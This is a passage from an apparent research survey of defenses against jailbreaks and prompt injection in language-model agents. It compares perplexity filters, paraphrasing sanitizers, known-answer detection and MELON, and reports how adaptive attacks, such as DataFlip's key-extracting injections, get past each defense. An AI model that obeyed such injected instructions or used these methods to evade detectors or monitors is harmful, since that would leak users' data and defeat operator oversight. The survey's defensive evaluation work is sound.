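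LatentBreak's success rates on these two models are high partly because the models already complied with 34% and 43% of the unchanged requests. Llama-3-8B complied with none of the unchanged requests, and LatentBreak succeeded against it 28.3% of the time without the filter and 23.9% with it. The attack also needs access to the model's internals, so an outsider could not run it directly on a company's private model. Mura and colleagues leave open whether prompts built on one model would work on another.

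Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026), in *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, pooled the prompts from four attack methods and removed the 20% with the highest perplexity. That left 213 prompts from GCG and 1,038 or 1,039 from each of the others, which were two versions of the template-based AutoDAN and the researchers' own RefDiv. RefDiv targets systems that generate several answers and choose the best. Of the remaining prompts, 42.7% of RefDiv's were successful jailbreaks, compared with 28.6% of GCG's.

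The test by Nahin and colleagues is too weak to support their conclusion that low perplexity invalidates the defense. The pool contained no harmless prompts, and about a quarter of it came from GCG, so GCG prompts filled nearly the whole quota for removal and left little room to remove other prompts. The test does show that GCG's text has higher perplexity than almost everything the other methods produce. Template-based AutoDAN lost few prompts in this test but failed completely in the tests by Mura and colleagues, most likely because a score for the whole prompt hides the odd phrases.

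Whole-text filters still do badly against fluent templates. The attack in *NeuronFuzz* (2026) replaces selected words in a template with others that fit the context. A filter based on the small model GPT-2 lowered the attack's success rate by only 2 to 8 percentage points across five models.

An attacker may not need an optimizer to evade a perplexity filter. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 jailbreak prompts that use role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios, mainly from public sources such as online forums and code repositories. They ran each prompt on six models at five thresholds. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. That is about 69 successes per threshold, nearly all of them on two weakly protected models. The other four models refused most or all of the prompts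 on their own.

This was a static attack, and it succeeded because people had written the prompts in ordinary language. Alon and Kamfonas, who proposed the version of the filter that Pratap and colleagues audited, had already warned that it does not work on such prompts.

In some settings, the attacks are more fluent than the legitimate text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports perplexities for documents planted in collections that a language model searches for answers. Among financial texts, the planted documents averaged 11.4 and the genuine ones 20.1, so a filter that blocks high perplexity would remove genuine documents first. Blocking low perplexity instead would not help, because it would discard the most fluent genuine documents. On two collections of general questions, a random planted document had higher perplexity than a random genuine one 55% and 76% of the time, which leaves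 too much overlap for a usable threshold.

### Effects on later checks

All of these attacks are evasion, because a perplexity filter only passes or blocks text. They would become laundering only if a later component treated fluency as evidence of safety.

The filter could still do harm by changing which attacks people send. Suppose that half of 100 attacks are gibberish and half are fluent, and that a second check catches 90% of the gibberish and 40% of the fluent ones. Without a perplexity filter, 35 attacks get through. A filter that blocks all the gibberish reduces this to 30. But if every attacker then switches to fluent text, 60 get through, which is worse than having no filter. This happens only if attackers switch because of the filter and other checks catch a smaller share of fluent attacks than of gibberish.

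The evidence on the second condition is mixed. Nahin and colleagues ran RefDiv's prompts through four widely used safety classifiers, and the prompts built on Llama-3.1-8B got past them about 82% of the time on average. They report no comparable figure for gibberish, so fluency may not be the reason. Zhan and colleagues got past a trained classifier using a version of GCG that optimized against it and did not require the strings to be readable. The classifier's detection rate fell from 61% to 1% on the Vicuna agent and to 10% on the Llama agent.

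In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to judge whether its own input contained an injection. The model detected 69% of attacks that ended in a string of random-looking tokens, and 65% and 88% of attacks from two methods that write in natural language. As a group, the fluent attacks were no harder to detect, perhaps because the gibberish attacks also contained a readable instruction.

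Other statistics can also reveal attacks that perplexity misses. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) track the model's uncertainty before each token, whereas perplexity depends on how unlikely the actual token was. Their detector uses the developer's fixed instructions to set a baseline for uncertainty, then keeps a running total of how far the user's text exceeds it. The total falls back after a brief spike but grows over a long run of slightly uncertain tokens, and the detector raises an alarm if it gets too large.

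They tested the detector on 1,012 attacks from five optimization methods and 1,012 harmless prompts, chosen to have similar perplexities so that a whole-text filter would do no better than chance. On Llama-2-7B, the detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt 88% of the time, compared with 46% for whole-text perplexity. However, the attack methods all predate the detector. An attacker who knew about it could also optimize for low uncertainty, as earlier attackers did for low perplexity.

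Mura et al. and Nahin et al. used software to judge their prompts, so their results offer no evidence about human readers. Fluent attacks may well be harder for people to notice than strings of fragments, which are obviously out of place.

### False positives and the remaining use

Plenty of legitimate text is hard to predict. When Jain and colleagues ran their filters on ordinary instructions, the whole-text version blocked 6.3% of them on average and the windowed version blocked 8.9%. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% to 16%, depending on which model computed the scores. They considered blocking about one legitimate prompt in ten unacceptable.

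Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics may naturally have high perplexity, and that no single threshold may suit every subject. They did not measure false positives on such material. Windowed filters would probably have more trouble with it, because the window that prevents an attacker from diluting an odd string with ordinary prose also prevents that prose from diluting a harmless link. If a web address takes up ten tokens at 7 nats each, a window over it has a perplexity of about 1,100, above the threshold of roughly 1,000 that Alon and Kamfonas found best for catching GCG strings. Averaged with 40 ordinary tokens, the same address brings the perplexity of the whole text to only about 45.

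An operator can set the threshold high enough to keep false positives rare, at least on one kind of text. Shi and colleagues set it to allow a 1% false positive rate for two generations of Gemini. On Gemini 1.5, where their harmless examples were spam emails, the filter detected 75% of the gibberish attacks on the Flash model and 69% on the Pro model, but it detected none of the natural-language attacks.

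On Gemini 2.0, the filter did little to stop even gibberish attacks. The attacker hid instructions in a calendar event to make the model leak the user's passport number. The best gibberish attack succeeded 98.6% of the time with no defense and 97.8% with the filter. The best attack from TAP succeeded 99.8% of the time with the filter. The contrast with Gemini 1.5 is partly due to how the results were measured. A detection rate covers all the attack texts, but Shi and colleagues report the success rate of the single best text from each method. If a filter catches three quarters of an attacker's texts, the attacker can reuse one from the remaining quarter against every victim.

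The researchers had optimized these static attacks against Gemini with no filter. Optimizing against the filtered system lowered the best success rate for two of the three methods, to 68.0% for gibberish and 62.4% for TAP. Shi and colleagues suspect that the filtered system provided poor guidance for the search, so the lower rates are not evidence of extra protection.

The filter still works well for one narrow purpose, catching raw gibberish. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) compares two versions of an automated attack, one of which uses a language model to keep its prompts natural. A perplexity filter was set to a threshold that 1% of 735 real user prompts exceeded. It flagged every prompt from the version without that language model and about two thirds of those meant to sound natural, so attempts at fluency do not always succeed.

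The check can also add very little computation, because a model already computes the necessary probabilities as it processes text. A check that takes so little computation and forces attackers to give up the simplest optimizers has some value even if it stops few determined attackers. Jain and colleagues suggest applying a further defense, such as paraphrasing the prompt, when the score is high, so that a user can still get an answer after a false alarm.

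## Paraphrasing and rewriting defenses

A rewriting defense has a second language model, the rewriter, restate untrusted text and gives the main model the new version, whereas a perplexity filter can only pass or block a suspicious text. Rewriting works well against attacks that depend on exact wording, because an optimized string of tokens loses its effect when a few tokens change, and a rewriter asked to paraphrase gibberish will usually leave it out.

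Paraphrasing defenses keep a text's meaning and discard its wording, so an instruction that works through its meaning can pass through them. Suppose a badly spelled email in capital letters falsely claims that a supplier has a new bank account. A faithful paraphrase repeats the claim in neat prose. The agent is just as likely to believe it, and the paraphrase has removed the odd spelling that might have alerted a detector or a person.

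Rewriting can fail in three ways. The attacker's instruction may survive the rewrite, the rewriter may follow the instruction, or the rewrite may hide where the text came from. Several studies have measured how often attacks succeed despite rewriting. There is less evidence that rewriters follow the instructions, and the risk of hiding the text's origin is so far only theoretical.

### Attacks that depend on exact wording

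In 2023, Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase prompts that ended in GCG strings. The attack's success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests without the string. On Guanaco-7B it fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% for requests without the string. Alpaca-7B complied with 95% of harmful requests even without the string, so removing it could not help much. The attack's success rate on that model still fell from 96% to 88%, because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request.

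The paraphraser showed no sign of laundering on Vicuna, where it did not turn any failed attack into a successful one. Retokenization, a milder edit, gave a hint of it. It keeps the words but splits some tokens into smaller pieces, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing". This cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but raised Vicuna's compliance with bare harmful requests from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suggest that models trained to refuse do so less reliably when the usual tokens are broken up. The effect is not general, since Falcon-7B's compliance with bare requests fell slightly.

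An attacker who knows the paraphraser might use it in the attack. Jain and colleagues describe a method in which the attacker first finds a string that jailbreaks the main model, then finds an input that makes the paraphraser output that string. They demonstrated the second step on Llama-2-7B-chat, which returned all ten tokens of a chosen string. A complete attack would be laundering, because the paraphraser would produce the harmful string. The demonstration required full access to the paraphraser, and they expected the attack to be harder without it.

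### Attacks that survive the rewrite

Injections written in natural language are a harder test for paraphrasing. Shi and colleagues used another model to paraphrase the retrieved text before Gemini read it. They tested this defense against gibberish strings and two methods that write readable injections. Actor Critic uses a model to revise the injection based on a score derived from Gemini's output probabilities, while TAP needs only Gemini's responses. The table gives the success rate, in percent, of the best text from each method.

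| Attack | Gemini 1.5 Flash, no defense | Gemini 1.5 Flash, static attack on paraphrasing | Gemini 2.0 Flash, no defense | Gemini 2.0 Flash, static attack on paraphrasing | Gemini 2.0 Flash, adaptive attack on paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 84.4 | 0 | 98.6 | 17.6 | 4.8 |
| Actor Critic | 97.6 | 1 | 96.8 | 53.0 | 31.2 |
| TAP | 82.4 | 40 | 100 | 77.4 | 95.2 |

On Gemini 1.5, paraphrasing stopped nearly all the Actor Critic attacks, so attacks written in readable text can also depend on their exact wording. Paraphrasing was much less effective on Gemini 2.0, but the results are only roughly comparable because the earlier test used emails and the later one used calendar events. TAP was the most successful attack against paraphrasing on both models. One TAP injection from a related test presents stealing a passport number as a necessary step in server maintenance, and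 a faithful paraphrase would keep that story.

Adapting the attack to the paraphraser raised TAP's success from 77.4% to 95.2%, after about 1,080 queries. It lowered the success of the other two methods, probably because the defended system guided the search poorly, as with the perplexity filter. An attacker can try both the original and adapted attacks and keep the better one, so the lower figures should not reassure a defender.

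Zhan and colleagues also got past the paraphrasing defense more than half the time, but they had full access to it, whereas TAP only needed to query the system.

### Attacks in professional language

The best evidence for paraphrasing comes from attacks written in fluent prose. Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, tested injections written in the professional language of the surrounding document. In a financial report, for example, the planted text might read like an analyst's note recommending a different rating. The text is meant to change the agent's conclusion, but it contains no command to ignore earlier instructions.

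Pai used 45 tasks, split equally among financial, legal and general documents, and ran each one twice with different injections. A language model wrote each injection after reading the whole document. Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the documents in neutral language before the agent read them. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, without and then with paraphrasing.

| Agent's model | All tasks | Financial | Legal | General |
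|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4 → 4.4 | 26.7 → 6.7 | 13.3 → 3.3 | 3.3 → 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2 → 10.0 | 33.3 → 13.3 | 6.7 → 3.3 | 26.7 → 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.1 → 3.3 | 30.0 → 3.3 | 23.3 → 6.7 | 10.0 → 0.0 |

Paraphrasing also did better than Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, which left success rates of 11.1%, 24.4% and 20.0% on the three models.

The figures only partly support Pai's warning that financial text remains the greatest risk. After paraphrasing, the attack success rate for financial tasks was the highest of any subject on Haiku, equal to that for general tasks on Llama, and above that for legal tasks on Gemini. Each subject's rate comes from 30 attempts, so 6.7% means two successes. On all three models, paraphrasing reduced attack success by a slightly larger proportion for financial tasks than overall. More risk remained on Haiku because financial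 attacks had succeeded so often before paraphrasing.

Pai attributes the benefit to the rewrite's neutral tone, which removes the air of authority these injections rely on while keeping the facts. In one example, a document described a fund's risk as medium-high, and the planted commentary called that overly conservative and said the true risk was low. Gemini answered "low" without a defense, but after the rewrite it answered "medium-high" and cited the fund's actual holdings.

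This explanation is plausible, but Pai did not test it. Haiku may instead have detected some planted passages and left them out. Paraphrasing also cut the success rate of blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions from 38.9% to zero on Gemini, even though a paraphrase could easily keep the meaning of such a command. That suggests the rewriter was removing or neutralizing instructions as well as softening their tone. Comparing the rewritten documents with the originals would help show whether it was.

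The model that wrote the attacks was given the document but not the paraphrasing defense, so they count as static attacks however well they fit the text. Pai leaves open whether an attacker could write a financial injection that survives neutral rewriting. TAP's results on Gemini 2.0 suggest that a search with feedback from the defended system might find one, though TAP's injections were meant to trigger an action, while the financial injections are meant to change a judgment. The documents were also synthetic, and Haiku both rewrote them and judged whether each attack had succeeded.

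### Sanitizers that delete or correct

Some defenses try to change only the suspicious parts of a text. DataFilter, one of the filters in the AutoDojo tests, writes out a cleaned copy of the data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 19,000 ordinary examples and three attacked copies of each, made by inserting an instruction from another example at the start, at the end or somewhere in the middle. The ordinary examples taught the model to copy harmless data unchanged.

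The filter needs the request because harmless data also contains commands. An early version that was not given the request stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, but only by deleting every sentence that looked like an instruction, including items on legitimate to-do lists.

A sanitizer that generates text can also make mistakes that deletion would avoid. Early versions sometimes removed an injection and then invented an ending for the document, or repeated their output endlessly. Wang and colleagues added training examples that end abruptly to prevent invented endings, and a special token marking the end of the data to prevent repetition. They also filter each field of structured data separately, because rewriting a whole record could break its format.

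On AgentDojo, with an agent running GPT-4o, DataFilter cut the success rate of the strongest static attack from 42.5% to zero. The researchers then ran an automated search of the kind Nasr and colleagues used, with knowledge of the defense. This attack succeeded 83% of the time with DataFilter and 100% with no defense. Some successful injections posed as necessary steps in the user's task.

A sanitizer can also correct the language of a text without looking for instructions. *PARASITE* (Pham and Le, 2025) tested this on system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. People download such prompts from public marketplaces, and an attacker could upload one that makes a model answer certain questions falsely and most others normally. The PARASITE attack searches for a fluent prompt that does this, then refines it with synonyms and small typing errors.

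Pham and Le had GPT-4o-mini clean the poisoned prompts, either by correcting spelling and grammar or by thoroughly rephrasing them. They scored how closely each target model's answers matched the ones the attacker chose, on a scale from 0 to 100. On questions with two options, correcting the prompts lowered DeepSeek-7B's score only from 58.9 to 55.8. Rephrasing lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 73.0 to 64.3.

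They conclude that the attack depends on the prompt's meaning, not its typos. The two-option results offer some support, although a model that guessed would match the attacker about half the time. The evidence from open-ended questions is weaker. Qwen scored 58.4 after rephrasing, but a handwritten prompt with no optimization had scored 58.6, so rephrasing may have removed most of the optimization's effect.

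Sanitizers can also follow fixed rules instead of using a language model. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) studied how well such rules handle attacks that the rule writers had not seen. They protected Laya, a small model that chooses among named options and generates no text. They based their sanitizer on four families of attacks. It removes some invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters and deletes sentences containing phrases such as "ignore the previous instructions". Before running any other attacks, they froze the sanitizer's code and recorded a digital fingerprint of it as proof.

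The sanitizer cut the success rate of injected sentences from the known families by 72%, from 22.9% to 6.5%, on the researchers' own fine-tuned version of Laya. Against new kinds of sentence, it cut the rate by only 27%, from 36.8% to 27.0%. An attacker who could try 34 unfamiliar strings on each item and keep the best one succeeded 84.2% of the time, compared with 18.3% for the average string.

Khan and P also wrote a broader sanitizer, knowing the full list of attack families but before seeing any results. It cut the success rate of the new sentences to 15.5% and that of new character tricks from 34.9% to 1.5%. The contrast suggests that much of a rule-based sanitizer's score depends on what its author knows about the test.

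The broader sanitizer also made one group of attacks more successful. Floods of irrelevant or misleading sentences succeeded 21.6% of the time without it and 26.6% with it, which meets the on-and-off test for laundering. This may be because the sanitizer deletes duplicate sentences. In a separate test, an injected sentence succeeded 30% of the time when it appeared once and 18% when it appeared eight times, so removing the copies could strengthen the attack. Khan and P did not test this explanation, and an effect on a small classifier may not carry over to chat models.

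### When the rewriter obeys or hides the source

A paraphrasing model reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can give it instructions directly. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) state in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* that paraphrasing models often carry out the injected task while rewriting. Jain and colleagues saw a harmless version of this when ChatGPT occasionally answered a user's instruction and returned the answer as the paraphrase. Their ten-token demonstration shows that an attacker can also deliberately control a paraphraser's output.

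Success rates for the whole system do not show how often the rewriter obeys an injection, because they measure only the main model's final behavior. An experimenter would have to read the rewriter's output to tell whether it obeyed the injection or just failed to remove it. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this directly, with handwritten injections that told DataFilter to stop filtering or to treat the instruction as clean data. These succeeded 1% of the time or less, so training a rewriter to filter injections may help. The automated search succeeded 83% of the time, but that figure does not show whether DataFilter obeyed the injections or mistook them for legitimate data.

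Datta and colleagues avoid the problem by using a model that cannot generate text. It scores whether each sentence supports or contradicts the user's request, and a program deletes the outliers along with closely related neighbors. An attacker may still be able to manipulate the scores, but cannot make the model carry out an instruction in generated text.

Rewriting can also hide a message's source, even when the rewriter works perfectly. The email about a new bank account ends up in the same clean prose as the system's own summaries. If a later detector relies on strange wording, or an agent trusts internal summaries more than outside mail, the rewrite helps the attacker. None of these studies ran a detector on the same attacks before and after rewriting, so the size of the effect is unknown. It would be small where detectors catch few attacks even before rewriting. For example, GPT-5 and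 three other checks each flagged fewer than 7% of PARASITE's prompts with their typos intact.

Pai's experiment offers some indirect evidence, because one version marked the paraphrased documents as untrusted. Compared with paraphrasing alone, the marking prevented one more attack out of 90 on Haiku, made no difference on Llama and allowed two more on Gemini. The visible markers therefore had little effect, but the agents had no separate rule for trusting internal text, so the experiment could not show what happens when a system loses track of a document's origin. A developer can reduce the risk by running detectors on the original text and storing its source separately, where the rewriter cannot change it.

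### Lost detail and added delay

Rewriting seems to do the most harm when the text is itself an instruction. When Jain and colleagues paraphrased ordinary user requests, the quality of the models' answers fell by about 10% to 15%. ChatGPT sometimes answered a request instead of paraphrasing it, which may account for part of the drop, and the limit of 100 tokens per paraphrase could also have removed details. Pham and Le found a larger loss on system prompts. After GPT-4o-mini corrected only their spelling and grammar, Qwen's score on harmless open-ended questions fell from 41.6 to 21.7.

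Paraphrasing retrieved documents did less damage. Shi and colleagues found no loss of quality in 10,000 summaries of spam emails. In Pai's tests, agents completed more of their legitimate tasks with paraphrasing. The share on Llama rose from 75.0% to 87.2%, largely because Llama refused fewer tasks. But summaries and overall judgments need only the gist of a document. Shi and colleagues warn that paraphrasing could do more harm to complicated or detailed text, which their data might not have captured. An agent that needs an exact account number, web address or line of code could fail if paraphrasing changed a single character.

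Sanitizers that leave most of the text alone should preserve such details better. An agent running GPT-4o completed 79.4% of AgentDojo tasks with DataFilter and 81.4% without it. But even careful deletion can remove useful text. Datta and colleagues' method always removes at least one sentence, even from a document that contains no attack, although they report that this hardly affects the answers.

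Rewriting also adds a delay, because the rewriter has to finish before the main model can start. A classifier can run at the same time as the main model, and the system can discard the answer if the classifier flags the input. Pai estimates that paraphrasing adds one to two seconds per document. Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter adds about half a second per task, which is 4% of the total time with GPT-5.1 and 17.5% with the faster GPT-4o. An agent has to wait each time it reads something new, so paraphrasing ten documents one after another would add 10 to 20 seconds.

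## Detectors that rely on a hidden test

A model's tendency to obey the text it processes can make it fail as a rewriter, but a detector can use that tendency to find injected instructions. Known-answer detection gives a model a simple instruction with a known answer, adds the untrusted text, and takes a wrong answer as a sign that the text contains a competing instruction. MELON, which hides the user's request and runs the agent again, relies on a similar test. Both detectors did very well against static attacks, but adaptive attacks defeated them.

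### The secret string

Known-answer detection usually uses a separate detecting model, which reads the untrusted text before the main model does. The system generates a random string called the key, perhaps seven letters long. It then asks the detecting model to repeat the key once and ignore whatever follows, and places the untrusted text directly after this request. The system passes the text to the main model if the reply contains the key and blocks it otherwise.

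An ordinary email about a meeting contains nothing that competes with the request to repeat the key, so the model should repeat it. But if the email also orders its reader to forward bank statements, a model that obeys will probably write about them and leave out the key. The attacker has almost no chance of guessing the key, because a seven-letter key has about 8 billion possible values.

The detecting model therefore has to return the key reliably on harmless text but be easily diverted by injected instructions. Off-the-shelf models can block most harmless text because they don't return the key even when nothing competes with the request. DataSentinel, a defense from 2025, addresses this with further training that rewards the model for returning the key on harmless examples and for following the injected instruction, and so failing the test, on contaminated ones. The training alternates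 between searching for injections that the current detector misses and adjusting the model to catch them. This deliberately makes the model more likely to follow injected instructions. Nasr and colleagues recount that DataSentinel caught almost all attacks in its original evaluation, including some adaptive ones.

### Injections that ask for the key

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) identified a structural flaw in this method. The attacker doesn't know the key, but it is in the same prompt as the attacker's text, and the detector catches an injection only if the model obeys that text. An injection can therefore tell the model to return the key if the prompt asks for one, and otherwise to do the attacker's task. The detecting model obeys and returns the key, so the text passes the test. The main model then receives the same text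 with the user's request, which doesn't ask for a key, and does the attacker's task.

Let $\epsilon_1$ be the probability that the detecting model follows the test instruction despite an injection, and $\epsilon_2$ the probability that it follows the injection. The detector misses a naive injection with probability $\epsilon_1$. It misses an informed injection, which asks for the key, with probability $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$, because the model outputs the key whichever instruction it follows. Suppose the model follows the test 30% of the time, the injection 60% of the time, and neither 10% of the time. The detector then misses 30% of naive injections and 90% of informed ones. If training lowers $\epsilon_1$ to 1% and raises $\epsilon_2$ to 98%, the detector misses only 1% of naive injections but 99% of informed ones.

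To check that the model was obeying the injection, Choudhary and colleagues ran 500 tests, each with a different random key. The injection asked for the key followed by a particular word, which the model would have no reason to add if it were following only the test instruction. DataSentinel's model returned both the key and the word in 94.8% of the tests.

They then tested the full attack, DataFlip, on seven language tasks, such as spotting spam and correcting grammar. The injected task differed from the one the user requested. DataSentinel's detection rate was as low as 1.5% (1.33% in the detailed results) and stayed below 13% for six of the seven injected tasks. The exception was summarization, the task used to train the detector, at 53.5%.

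The attack's success rate reached about 88% for sentiment analysis on Claude 4 Sonnet, compared with about 94% without any detector. The rate here measures how well the main model did the attacker's task on texts that got past the detector. By the on-and-off test this is evasion, since the detector failed to stop the attack but did not help it. The attacker had to know how the test was worded but needed no optimization or access to the models' internals. The contaminated texts contained only the attacker's words, which made the attack more effective but would also make it easier for a person to notice.

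Choudhary and colleagues also compared DataSentinel's model with Mistral-7B, the model it was trained from. The table gives the range across the seven tasks, in percent. The naive attack combines familiar tricks such as telling the model to ignore earlier instructions.

| Detecting model | Harmless texts blocked | Naive attacks missed | DataFlip attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 79–100 | 0.8–8.5 | 4.5–11.7 |
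| DataSentinel | 0–1 | 0 | 46.5–98.7 |

They conclude that the training barely helped against naive attacks and made the detector far worse against informed ones. The second conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the untrained model could hardly tell attacks from harmless texts. On average, it blocked about 92% of DataFlip attacks but also about 88% of harmless texts. It resisted DataFlip largely because it seldom returned the key for any text. The 94.8% extraction rate is better evidence that obedience is the problem.

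Nasr and colleagues beat DataSentinel in another way. They gave an attacking model the methods section of the DataSentinel paper and trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for redirecting the main model and for getting the detecting model to return the key. The main model was asked to judge a text's sentiment, and the attack tried to make it classify the text as spam or not spam instead, or the reverse. The attack got past the detector in every case, and the main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. The attacking model made almost no progress until, partway through training, it found a few texts that partly worked. It then improved abruptly.

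The successful text they print redefines the user's task, treating sentiment as a clue to whether a message is spam. It mentions neither a key nor a test. Text like this may not interfere at all with a request to repeat a string. If it doesn't, even a detector that never let an injection extract its key would miss it.

### Running the agent twice

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for injections in an agent's behavior. An agent's next action normally depends on both the user's request and the data it has read. If an injection has taken over, the action depends mostly on the data, so hiding the request should barely change what the agent does.

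Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, MELON pauses the call and runs the same model again on everything the tools have returned so far. This masked run replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as a request to summarize the content and carry out any instructions in it. Harmless content should lead to no tool calls in the masked run. If the run produces calls, MELON compares short descriptions of them with a description of the proposed call, and stops the agent if the cosine similarity exceeds 0.8. For emails, it compares the recipients and ignores the message, so that small differences in wording don't hide a match.

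MELON also stores the tool calls from earlier masked runs, because a masked run has no user task and may reach the injected task several steps before the real run does. A simpler design would raise an alarm whenever the masked run called a tool. But many injections succeed only when the agent has nothing else to do, so this design would interrupt real runs that were going well.

On GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate of four static attacks from 16.1% to 0.24%. It also roughly doubled the cost of running the model, and the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 80.4% to 68.0%.

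The detector raised false alarms on nine tasks (9.3%). In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Relevance filters fail on these action-open tasks for much the same reason. Zhu and colleagues count the nine alarms as genuine security concerns. That is a fair description of the risk, but the alarms still prevent the agent from completing what the user asked for.

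Of 66 attacks that MELON missed, nearly three quarters worked through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. MELON compares only tool calls, so it cannot detect these.

### What MELON assumes about the attacker

An injection gets past MELON if it works next to the user's request but not next to the neutral one. MELON therefore depends on the attacker not knowing about the neutral request and not finding such an injection by accident. Nasr and colleagues tested both conditions with their automated search. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without explicit information about the defense, because some of the injections it found happened to work only in the run with the user's request. When they gave the search full information about the paper and its implementation, it quickly learned to write injections that behaved differently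 in the two runs. Success rose to 95%, so keeping the method secret would have lowered the success rate by at most 19 percentage points.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against four models, with MELON and with no defense. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to resist injections.

| Agent's model | Static, no defense | Static, MELON | Adaptive, no defense | Adaptive, MELON |
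|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 0 | 100 | 89 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 0 | 75 | 71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35 | 23 | 100 | 95 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5 | 0 | 96 | 84 |

Among the cases where the search succeeded, MELON raised the median number of queries before the first success from 58 to 110 on GPT-5 Mini and from 37 to 77 on Meta SecAlign, but barely changed it on Llama. Even 110 queries would be practical for an attacker who can run a copy of the agent.

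The human competitors, who didn't know which defenses they might be facing, had more trouble. In one scenario that the organizers ran with and without MELON, the share of submissions that succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. It also fell in four of the other five model settings and rose slightly in the fifth, from 1.9% to 2.4%. The competitors still found 69 successful injections. MELON seems to be a much bigger obstacle to attackers who give up after a few ideas than to those who can keep trying.

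### Fresh secrets, random tests and separate channels

Known-answer detection and MELON both judge a text by how a model behaves after reading it, so an attacker can write the text to steer that behavior and change the verdict. The same attack can work on any test that runs in the same channel as the untrusted text.

Known-answer detection already draws a new secret key for each check, but this doesn't stop DataFlip, which works without knowing the key. *PromptLocate* (2025) describes another attack, which tries candidate keys and searches for text that makes the detecting model return whichever key it was given. The PromptLocate method builds on DataSentinel to find the malicious part of a document, and its evaluation covers eight adaptive attacks. But it runs only after a detector has flagged the document, so it doesn't protect against an injection that has passed the detector's test.

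Randomizing the test may help a little more. Zhu and colleagues tried four alternatives to MELON's neutral request, including a grammar check and a translation. With each, the most effective static attack on GPT-4o succeeded less than 1.5% of the time, so a system could pick one at random without losing much protection. But an attacker who cannot predict the test can describe the user's task instead. One injection that beat MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro told the model to take the harmful step for the kind of request the user had made and a decoy action for any other request. Changing the neutral request would do little to stop such an injection. Choudhary and colleagues make the same argument against hiding the wording of the known-answer test. Randomizing forces the attacker to guess what the user will ask, but that may be easy when the injected text is in a calendar event, for example.

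Zhu and colleagues also propose running many neutral requests and averaging the similarity scores. If an attack's expected score $\mu$ is above the threshold $\theta$, then the probability that $n$ independent checks miss it is at most

$$\exp\left(-2n(\mu-\theta)^2\right)$$

With $\mu=0.7$, $\theta=0.5$ and 100 checks, the chance of missing an attack is at most about 0.03%. This guarantee holds only while $\mu$ stays above $\theta$, and an injection that behaves differently in masked runs lowers the score in all of them together. If $\mu$ falls to 0.3, the same math implies that the 100 checks will miss the attack at least 99.97% of the time. The checks would also require 100 extra runs of the model at each step.

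Choudhary and colleagues considered two further repairs to known-answer detection. First, a developer could train the detecting model on injections that ask for the key, but attackers can reword such a request in endless ways. The training would also have to teach the model to obey injections in general but disobey these. Second, the system could test every run of consecutive sentences separately and block the whole text if any run failed. A document of 100 sentences has 5,050 such runs, and the method assumes that at least one of them contains a naive instruction.

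A separate channel would remove the flaw but defeat the test, because known-answer detection measures whether a text interferes with an instruction, and the model has to read the two together for interference to occur. Choudhary and colleagues suggest examining the detecting model's internal processing instead of trusting its answer. *BASIS* (2026) describes a detector of this general kind, which reads the model's attention, the internal weights that control how much each token draws on the others. The detector does not use the model's answer, so an injection cannot pass by making the model give the right one. But the injection still affects the attention, so an attacker can search for text that produces a harmless-looking pattern. The adaptive attacks in *BASIS* do this with versions of GCG and AutoDAN that also minimize the detector's score. The attacker's task is then similar to fooling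 an ordinary classifier, which Choudhary and colleagues consider substantially harder than beating known-answer detection.

A system-level defense can take the decision away from the model. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyzes an agent that has access to a user's secret and summarizes an email. The email contains an instruction to fetch the attacker's web address with the secret attached. The model follows the instruction, but a monitor denies the request because it withdrew the fetching tool as soon as the agent read untrusted text. The paper proves that this holds for every run of the agent in its formal model. The email's wording makes no difference, because the monitor responds to the fact that the agent read it. The same rule would also stop the agent, once it had read an email, from fetching a page that the user wanted.

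Nasr and colleagues left out defenses that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks would fail against such defenses in most of their chosen scenarios. They add that these defenses suit only some tasks. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) have since run adaptive attacks on both kinds of defense in *MetaPI*. They tested MELON, Meta SecAlign and two system-level defenses, CaMeL and DRIFT, on agents that work with personal apps, customer service and a command line. None of the four consistently combined strong security with strong performance on the user's tasks.

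## Classifier thresholds and what each verdict reveals

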